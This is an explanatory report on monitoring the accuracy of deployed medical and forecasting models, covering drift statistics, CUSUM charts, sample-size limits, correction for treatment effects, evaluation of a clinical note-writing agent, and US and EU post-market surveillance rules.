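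A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The rule ignores sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of current cases. This average is 0.009 for 1,000 patients and 0.09 for 100, so a clinic that sees 100 patients a month would exceed 0.1 in about one month in three even if nothing had changed.

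Checking more inputs produces more false alarms. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. If an analyst tests 48 independent inputs at the usual 5% level, at least one will raise a false alarm in 91% of checks. The analyst can demand stronger evidence for each input, but will then notice real changes later. The PSI is also calculated for one input at a time, so it misses changes in the relationship between inputs, such as when high temperatures used to occur under heavy load and now occur when the pump is idling.

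### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once outcomes are known, the simplest check of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events. The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. If the predicted risks for 1,000 patients add up to 70 and 49 patients deteriorate, the ratio is 0.7, and the model has overestimated risk.

Chance also affects the ratio of observed to expected events. If a well-calibrated model predicts 70 events among 1,000 patients, the ordinary range is about 54 to 86 events, or a ratio of 0.77 to 1.23. With 100 patients and 7 expected events, the ordinary range is roughly 2 to 12, so the ratio could be 0.3 or 1.7 without anything being wrong.

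A ratio of 1 can also occur when errors cancel out. Suppose low-risk patients have 30 events where the model predicted 20, and high-risk patients have 40 where it predicted 50. Both totals are 70, but the model underestimated the risk for the first group and overestimated it for the second. Analysts therefore calculate the ratio separately for bands of predicted risk.

### Adding up small signs of trouble

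A monthly ratio starts from zero each month and discards what earlier months showed. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which came from industrial quality control in the 1950s, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement of error, and k is an allowance that the analyst subtracts each time. While the system works normally, this subtraction keeps returning the total to zero. When errors rise, the total climbs, and the chart raises an alarm once the total passes a limit, h.

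Suppose a grid operator's daily demand forecast normally has an average error of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the operator wants to know if the average has risen to 3%. A usual choice for k is 2.5, halfway between these averages. In this example, h is 4 and the forecast gets worse after day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
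| Error, % | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes on day 11, the sixth day of worse forecasts. No single day was extraordinary. A rule that reacted only to errors three standard deviations above normal, meaning above 5%, would have stayed silent throughout. With h at 3 the alarm would have come on day 9, but a lower limit also brings more false alarms. For this forecast the approximate averages are:

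| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 340 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 940 days | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 delays detection by four days and removes seven out of eight false alarms, which seems worthwhile for one forecast. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve and each day's error is independent of the last. Heatwaves last for days, so real forecasting errors cluster, and false alarms would be more frequent.

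The number of systems also matters, because an organisation that runs 50 such charts with h at 4 will get about one false alarm a week, and somebody has to investigate each one. A sensible limit therefore depends on the cost of an investigation and the harm that each day of delay could do, and no formula supplies either. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named missing baselines and the need for agreed thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

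### The shortage of true cases

For a rare condition, the supply of true cases limits the speed of detection. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of true cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the hospital sees 200 patients a day and 1% of them have the condition, it gets two true cases a day and needs 35 days to collect the required 70. If each diagnosis takes a month to confirm, the hospital needs more than two months to detect the fall.

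| Who is monitored | True cases a day | Time to reach 69 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 200 a day | 2 | 35 days |
| A group that makes up 10% of them | 0.2 | 345 days |
| All patients at a small hospital, 20 a day | 0.2 | 345 days |
| The same 10% group at the small hospital | 0.02 | More than 9 years |

Dolin and colleagues warn that monitoring only the average can miss a decline in one group. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% in a group with a tenth of the cases, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%. Smaller declines also take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 253 true cases, or 127 days at the larger hospital.

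The calculation also assumes a single test on a preset date. A hospital that repeats the test every morning will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time, so it needs a method designed for repeated checks, such as the cumulative sum chart. Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the wait, but it can hide a problem that affects only one of them. For a system that warns of dangerous equipment faults, even pooling may not be enough, since a utility with five such faults a year would need about 14 years to record 69.

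### Do changed inputs predict worse performance?

Evidence is mixed on whether a change in inputs can serve as an early warning of a fall in performance. Such a warning would be useful because true cases are so scarce.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied how to detect data drift in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that detects 14 kinds of abnormality. They compressed each image into a short list of numbers, added the model's outputs, and tested whether recent and older images could plausibly have come from the same source. The test detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed.

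Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. Their result also shows that an alarm for drift is not a reliable sign of worse performance, since a hospital that had taken the model offline at the alarm would have gained little in average accuracy. They recommend using such an alarm to trigger re-evaluation, a more modest use that the evidence supports. The alarm would be most useful where checking outputs by hand is too expensive to do all the time.

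Drift tests also need large samples. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the proportion of male patients, a test on 500 images never came close to detecting the change. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40% increase. A large radiology department may take that many chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. Sensitivity varied in ways the team could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients aged 65 and over had to increase by 30% before it detected the change.

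Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, distinguished detectable changes from harmful ones. They tested two public chest X-ray models on 2,000 images altered in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing their brightness. One monitor tracked the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes from an image before making a prediction. It raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations. A second monitor, which tracked the models' outputs, raised an alarm for 52%.

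The team then changed the internal representations only in directions that do not affect the output of the network's final layer. Every output stayed the same to more than ten decimal places. The first monitor still raised an alarm in all six tests, while the second raised none. A hospital using the first monitor would investigate changes that had no effect on its patients.

Badea and colleagues also tested whether the signals could predict how much worse a model had become. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). The shift in the average predicted probability worked best, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. The internal signals did no better than the guess. But when they measured harm as a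 loss of AUC, the internal signals did better than the shift in average probability, which did worse than guessing.

This makes it hard to recommend any one signal for general use. A hospital first has to decide which kind of decline matters, then check that its signal tracks that kind. The experiment used artificial alterations, and both models had AUCs below the team's minimum of 0.75. Neither limitation affects its demonstration that an alarm can be statistically correct and medically irrelevant.

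Two studies of health records are less encouraging than they first appear. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, used records of more than 40,000 patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on every year. The years fell into two groups whether the team compared the data or the models' performance, and the two groupings were significantly associated. The dividing line was the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international system of diagnosis codes. This was one event in twelve years, and the hospital knew the date in advance, so the study is weak evidence that such methods would warn of an unexpected decline.

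Subasri and colleagues found in their Toronto study that changes in test ordering had worsened a mortality model's performance. They also simulated using drift alarms to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that retraining this way raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. A gain that large is only possible if the unchanged model had fallen almost to the level of chance or below it, so it is not a good guide to the typical gain. The team tuned the alarm threshold, sample size and retraining window to its own data, and other hospitals would have to repeat that work.

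*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case from live use in which monitoring of the Clalit model's inputs caught a shift in laboratory values for LDH, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. The team reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction, and concluded that the shift could have affected the risk scores if the model had relied more heavily on LDH. Although this data fault was mostly harmless, input monitoring is still useful because the next fault may affect an important input and because broken feeds are easy to fix early.

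### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Some methods estimate accuracy without waiting for outcomes. The simplest uses the model's predicted risks. Suppose the model flags 100 patients with an average risk of 30% and leaves 900 unflagged with an average risk of 4%. If those risks are right, there are 30 true cases among the flagged patients and 36 among the others. The estimated positive predictive value is 30%, and the sensitivity is 30/66, or 45%.

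The method can detect a change in the mix of patients. But it assumes that the predicted risks are still calibrated, and concept drift breaks that assumption. If a new form of the disease doubles the number of cases among unflagged patients to 72, true sensitivity falls to 30/102, or 29%. The estimate stays at 45% because the inputs and predicted risks are unchanged.

A second approach trains another model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, which they consider too weak for a fair test of the approach. They also point out that any substitute for ground truth can fail, because a shift may change the substitute without changing the errors, or vice versa. These estimates can help a hospital decide where to use its limited capacity for checking, but it still needs some checked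 cases to find out whether the estimates are accurate.

### Correcting for treatment that the model triggers

When staff act on a model's predictions, successful treatment makes correct alerts look false, so the ground truth needs to be corrected. One remedy is to evaluate the model only on patients who did not get the treatment. However, these are mostly patients the model scored as low-risk, so an AUC calculated on them alone is biased.

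Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that the remedy can still work if the analyst checks calibration instead, comparing patients with the same predicted risk. This also requires either that doctors choose whom to treat using only information the analyst has, or that any hidden reasons for their choices bias the comparison by the same amount in every period, so that the bias cancels out when the analyst compares periods.

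The team built a cumulative sum chart on this principle and applied it to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the model that was left unchanged, while a version that the team kept retraining stayed calibrated. In simulations, greater trust in a model could delay detection, because if staff treat nearly everyone the model flags, hardly any untreated high-risk patients are left to check its predictions against.

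The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, compared six ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Some give extra weight to unusual patients. For example, if only one in ten flagged patients goes untreated, each untreated patient counts ten times, to stand in for the nine others whose untreated outcomes nobody can observe. In the simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a decline that affected everyone but among the slowest in other scenarios. The most reliable approach checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of several groups of patients. Unlike a count of right and wrong answers, it uses the size of each error, but the researchers note that the resulting statistic is harder to interpret.

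These charts can show that something has changed without measuring the model's current accuracy. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose formulas for that. In simplified form, they add the cases that treatment prevented back into the count:

Corrected positive predictive value = (flagged cases + prevented cases) / flagged patients

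Corrected sensitivity = 1 − unflagged cases / (all observed cases + prevented cases)

In the earlier sepsis example, staff treated all 170 flagged patients and prevented 40 cases. That left 40 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The corrected positive predictive value is 80/170, or 47%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. Both match the values from before anyone acted on the alerts.

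The hospital can't easily know that treatment prevented 40 cases, because it has to estimate both the effect of treatment and how much more often staff now give it. If it believes that treatment prevented only 20 cases, the formulas give 35% and 75%, and an unchanged model appears to have declined. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, the analyst has to know every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing.

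Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. The method covers only models that make one prediction per patient and influence staff only through alerts. It therefore doesn't cover a system like CHARTwatch, which updates its scores hourly and also sends staff a list of every patient's risk group.

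A randomised comparison avoids most of these assumptions. The hospital withholds the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measures the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the tool is part of normal care. This objection is strongest for tools with proven benefits. If a tool's benefit is unproven, withholding it from some patients would also provide evidence of whether it helps. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test for the prior question of whether a model's predictions change outcomes at all. The algorithm intervenes on a fixed number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer, so a hospital would have to repeat the test as practice changes.

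### Monitoring systems that write text

Most of these methods work only when the output is either right or wrong. But a generative system might write a clinical note, and two good notes on the same visit can differ in every sentence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework led by Google, combines fixed benchmarks, automated graders and expert review.

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. Running one every week, as well as after every announced update, is a good way for an operator to detect unannounced changes in the underlying model. The operator should compare the results question by question. Suppose a system answers 450 of 500 questions correctly in one run and 436 in the next. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the difference between 90% and 87% could easily be due to chance. But if 22 questions went from right to wrong and only 8 from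 wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

Benchmarks become less informative as they age. The questions may end up in a model's training data, so that it scores well because it was trained on the answers. The questions also stay the same while users learn to ask for other things, so a model's score can stay constant while users get worse answers.

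Expert review of a random sample of real outputs avoids both problems, but it is slow. If clinicians check 300 notes and find no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day, that would mean ten dangerous notes daily. According to the framework, two physicians' ratings also commonly diverge by 30% to 40% or more. The team can therefore mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the system, unless it sends some notes to several reviewers and re-scores a few old ones each time.

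Automated graders are language models that score the output of other models, usually against a written list of criteria. They can score every note, but they tend to give higher scores to long answers and to text from models like themselves. A grader is also an AI system that somebody has to test and monitor, and an update to it can abruptly change every score.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to test a grader. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for individual patient visits. Each rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a note's score is the weighted share it meets. Before writing a rubric, the clinician compared three to five AI-written notes on the visit and chose the best and the worst. The grader then scored each note three times, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than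 the worst note's highest.

Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the team used 1,646. Almost half failed, which shows how hard it is to write clinical judgement in a form that a program can apply. Among the rubrics used, the typical gap between the best and worst notes was 83 percentage points, partly because the team had discarded rubrics that did not separate them. Repeated scores of the same note were usually identical, so there was little random noise, but a grader can also make the same mistake every time.

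The team also compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a language model. For each visit, the team used both kinds of rubric to rank the same ten notes and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs. On later versions of the system, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the language model's, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics.

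This is less impressive than it sounds. On the earlier versions, clinicians had agreed more with each other than with the language model. On the later ones, half of the scores were above 94%, so the notes differed less and everyone's ranking of them was more arbitrary. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this effect but also credit some real improvement in the machine-written rubrics.

### The health-record agent

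The system in that research was Hyperscribe, an agent made by Canvas Medical that listens to a patient's visit and turns the conversation into entries in the health record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and plans. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, April 2026), reports how the company monitored and changed Hyperscribe. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed several of its authors.

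The team tested seven versions on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits by 168 patients. Each version wrote ten notes per case. The median score was 84% for the first version and stayed between 83% and 84% for the next three, which had new prompts, safeguards and data formats. It rose to 95% with the fifth version, when the team switched to newer underlying language models, and stayed there. The change of model evidently mattered more than the company's own engineering. The same test could have revealed a decline if the newer models had been worse. In the last three versions, about a quarter of notes still scored 80% or below.

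Once the system was live, the team relied on technical logs and comments from clinicians, collecting 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in the first month to 30% in the last, and praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues took this as evidence that their process for finding and fixing faults worked. The evidence is weak because the comments came from early adopters who chose to write, and Shah and colleagues do not compare the number of comments with the number of visits. The same trend would appear if clinicians had grown used to faults or stopped using the product.

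The comments revealed problems that the scores could not. One clinician found that the system had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced this kind of error to vague instructions for identifying speakers. After it rewrote the instructions and changed the speech recognition service, complaints about such errors nearly stopped. Another clinician could not stop a recording while it was paused, a fault that scoring finished notes would not expose. The paper also lists unexplained contamination of data between patients as an example of a problem needing longer investigation. Such an error could be dangerous even if it were too rare to change the median score.

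The logs measured how reliably the system completed test notes, not whether the notes were correct. About 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, and automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%.

Building the test took 919 hours of clinicians' time and about $330 in computing costs. Running it cost about $3,600 per version, or about $25,000 for all seven. A rubric written by a clinician cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for one written by a language model. For a company that changes its product every few weeks, this is an affordable way to catch a bad update before release. But the system wrote the scored notes for the test, so the 95% figure does not cover the notes that went into patients' records. To measure those, a hospital would have to have clinicians check a random sample of live notes against the recordings.

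## What must makers and hospitals monitor by law?

The law usually requires makers to monitor their products after release but lets them choose what to measure. The general device rules of the United States, the European Union and Britain do not mention sensitivity or calibration, or specify how often to check them. Hospitals have even fewer duties. EU hospitals will get their first substantial ones for AI devices in August 2028, unless a proposed revision of device law removes them first.

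### Binding duties in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the maker of an AI system that counts as a medical device to run a quality system, meaning written procedures for designing, producing and correcting the product. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules for quality systems have followed an international standard, ISO 13485. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes comments in which the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), a trade group, listed the clauses that matter after release. These clauses require makers to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control products that don't meet their requirements, and make improvements, including through surveillance of products on the market.

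FDA inspectors check these duties, but they work best for faults that somebody notices. A nurse complains about a leaking infusion pump, and the maker investigates. But if a model that marks tumours on scans starts to miss 20% of them instead of 10%, the radiologist just sees more unmarked scans and has nothing to complain about. A careful maker could base regular accuracy checks on the feedback clause, but the clause does not specify them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points to another gap, which is that the quality rules require makers to verify a released product again when they change its design, but a generative device can drift without a separate design change.

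The FDA can require more monitoring for particular devices. It can approve a device in the highest risk class on condition that the maker carries out further studies. Under section 522 of the device statute, it can order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices, generally for up to three years. These include devices whose failure would probably cause serious harm. It can also include monitoring in the "special controls" that all devices of one type must meet.

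Few AI devices are subject to conditions of approval. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports more than 1,240 authorised AI-enabled devices. Over 96% of them came through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At most about 50 took any other route.

US device law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but it does not require them to measure whether an AI system still works on their patients.

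### Recommendations and requests

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their life cycle. It recommends that makers plan how they will monitor performance after release, respond if it declines and inform users. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority of two lists of guidance planned for the year to September 2026. Even the final version would not be binding, because makers may satisfy the law in other ways. It can still influence them, since the FDA staff who wrote it also review their applications.

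FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, issued in September 2025, created no duties either. The agency observed that makers often evaluate AI devices with old data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which metrics, data sources and monitoring tools people were using, what led them to investigate further, and how they responded when performance declined. It was most interested in methods already in wide clinical use. These questions suggest that FDA was not close to prescribing a method.

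### Clinical software outside device law

Much of the software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) sets out:

- It does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
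- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The last criterion is the hardest to apply to AI. A doctor can check a drug-interaction warning by looking up the two drugs, but a risk score computed from dozens of measurements is much harder to check, even if the screen lists the main ones. In January 2026 the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

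No federal agency routinely checks the accuracy of excluded software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records, and from January 2025 its rules required makers of certified records to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how those tools were tested. At the end of that year, the health department proposed dropping this requirement. A separate anti-discrimination rule required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Neither rule requires anyone to check whether a model's sensitivity has fallen, so that is left to the hospital and its supplier.

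Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill on healthcare AI oversight. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would clarify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under ONC, and would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The committee took comments until 1 December 2026.

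### Are the existing controls enough?

The FDA's 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reported a split between device makers and users. AdvaMed, the largest US device trade group, argued that quality systems already provide robust ways to validate a design and monitor it after release. It warned that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said makers already collect device logs and complaints.

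The industry is right that the FDA would not need a separate system for AI. However, the existing clauses are broad enough to allow both good and poor monitoring programmes. If an inspector finds that a maker has only counted its complaints, there is no agreed standard of accuracy monitoring to compare this with.

MDMA argued more specifically that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after release. This is the weakest part of the industry's case. The Toronto mortality model lost accuracy for some patients because doctors ordered fewer tests, and that could happen to a locked model too.

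In its letter, the hospital association asks the FDA to match monitoring to risk, from periodic revalidation for some devices to continuous surveillance for others. Makers would have to track set metrics, investigate when a threshold is crossed and tell hospitals how the product is performing. The association argues that hospitals can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings they can't see, and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to try. The American College of Surgeons also wanted makers to do the monitoring.

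That argument is convincing about resources, but the maker can't calculate sensitivity without outcomes from the hospital's records. Putting the whole duty on makers would work only if hospitals had to supply that data, which the letter doesn't propose.

The association also wants decision-support tools exempt from any monitoring standard, partly because hospitals may build them for a specific problem and use them for only six months or so. Some tools fit that description, but others run for years, and much of the evidence of poor performance comes from models that predict sepsis or deterioration for ward staff. Exempting everything that hospitals call decision support would exclude many of the tools that most need checking.

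Patients asked for things that neither side had prioritized. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted evaluations to count extra visits, extra tests, delays and distress. Dan Noyes, who lives with a chronic illness and works on AI strategy, asked makers to disclose when they update a model. A report on accuracy would leave out all of this, even though a low positive predictive value in practice means false alarms, which can send a patient to two extra appointments.

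### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA returned to the subject with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions and no legal force. Generative devices accept open-ended requests, so a maker can't test every case in advance.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains with the agency's examples. The first axis is how independently the software acts:

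| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
| Gives information that directs an action | A strongly worded message to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of treatment orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection |

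The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases. The FDA may also rate software for patients as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive.

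A single conversation can move along the first axis, for example from general facts about chest pain to advice to stay at home. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design products that fall just inside the lighter category. Both are fair objections to a scheme that may decide how much monitoring a product needs.

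Before release, the FDA would test a device somewhat as a medical school tests a doctor, first with standard benchmarks and then with evidence from realistic or real clinical use. The FDA also describes three kinds of monitoring after release. The maker would periodically repeat the benchmarks and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. Clinicians would review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The maker would also look for drift caused by new kinds of patients or by changes in the data or underlying model.

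A maker would need all three, given the weaknesses of each method when used alone.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much testing or monitoring each level of risk would require, or which generative products count as devices. The agency would hold the maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, including any general-purpose model inside it. The FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help makers detect changes in such a model, and whether the model's developer might voluntarily file confidential information with the agency that device makers could cite.

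### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for relying more on monitoring after release and less on studies before it. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the real patients and continues as the product changes. Innolitics says this approach would save makers money and give the FDA more evidence. As a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the narrow scope of studies before release is sound.

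Accepting less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward makes sense for failures too rare for any affordable test to find, but much less sense for common ones. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before release would miss the problem about 61% of the time, so requiring that test would offer little protection. Monitoring is slow too. If clinicians review 300 of the 10,000 conversations held each month, they will wait nearly seven months on average to see the first dangerous one, and by then patients will have been given dangerous advice in about 33 conversations. If the device instead fails in one conversation out of 50, a test of 300 conversations would almost certainly reveal the problem before any patient was at risk.

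Monitoring also depends on somebody acting on the results. Before release, a maker that lacks evidence can't sell its product. Afterwards, the maker has customers and revenue, and the regulator has to show why the product should be changed or withdrawn. If the FDA accepted a monitoring plan with no threshold at which the maker must stop selling, it would give up its strongest position and get only reports in return.

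Lenz, who advises device companies, doubts that the agency will go through with it. Existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. The FDA is now running a small pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the requirement to get authorisation before release. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

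#### Does the FDA have the power?

The FDA says its discussion paper on generative AI does not address whether the ideas in it fit the agency's existing powers. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly require Congress to change the statute.

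The device statute already requires the FDA to consider whether controls after release could reduce the data needed for approval, so the agency has a legal basis for asking for somewhat less evidence in exchange for later monitoring. Requiring every maker to monitor its product for as long as it runs is legally harder, because surveillance orders cover only certain devices and generally end after three years. Special controls last longer, but the FDA has to set them for each type of device.

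Covington recalls that the FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority. These plans let makers carry out agreed updates without a new application. But those makers had asked for the plans, and the FDA would have less freedom to act without explicit authority if a maker refused to monitor.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. As in 2025, groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to answer for safety and performance. They argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is formal policy guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input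 On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

### Surveillance under European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires more of makers than the American rules do. Under Article 83, a maker can't just wait for complaints but must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The maker must write a surveillance plan with indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could affect that balance.

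The maker still chooses the indicators. A plan for a model like CHARTwatch could track AUC, positive predictive value or the number of complaints, and the Toronto figures show that two of these can move in opposite directions. The reporting cycle is also slow compared with drift. Makers must update a safety report at least once a year for devices in the two highest of the four risk classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for those in class IIa. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or above, where an independent company or institute, called a notified body, audits the maker's quality system.

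Hospitals that build their own devices get a partial exemption under Article 5(5), provided that they don't supply the devices to other organisations and no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. They must still review experience from clinical use and correct any problems they find. A hospital that builds its own model is in effect both maker and operator, and this review requirement is one of the few places where European device law already gives hospitals something like a monitoring duty.

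### Articles 26 and 72 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from operators, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Device makers can include this work in the surveillance they already carry out under device law.

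Article 26 covers operators, and it is the larger change. A hospital will have to:

- use the system according to the maker's instructions, and monitor it on the basis of those instructions
- give competent, trained people the job of overseeing it
- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as the hospital controls them
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
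- inform the maker and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk

The hospital monitors based on the maker's instructions, so the maker largely decides how demanding the duty is. A maker might instruct the hospital to compare 200 outputs with confirmed diagnoses every quarter, which is a clear task. But if it only instructs staff to watch for unusual results, the hospital could comply while learning almost nothing about accuracy. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which include many European hospitals.

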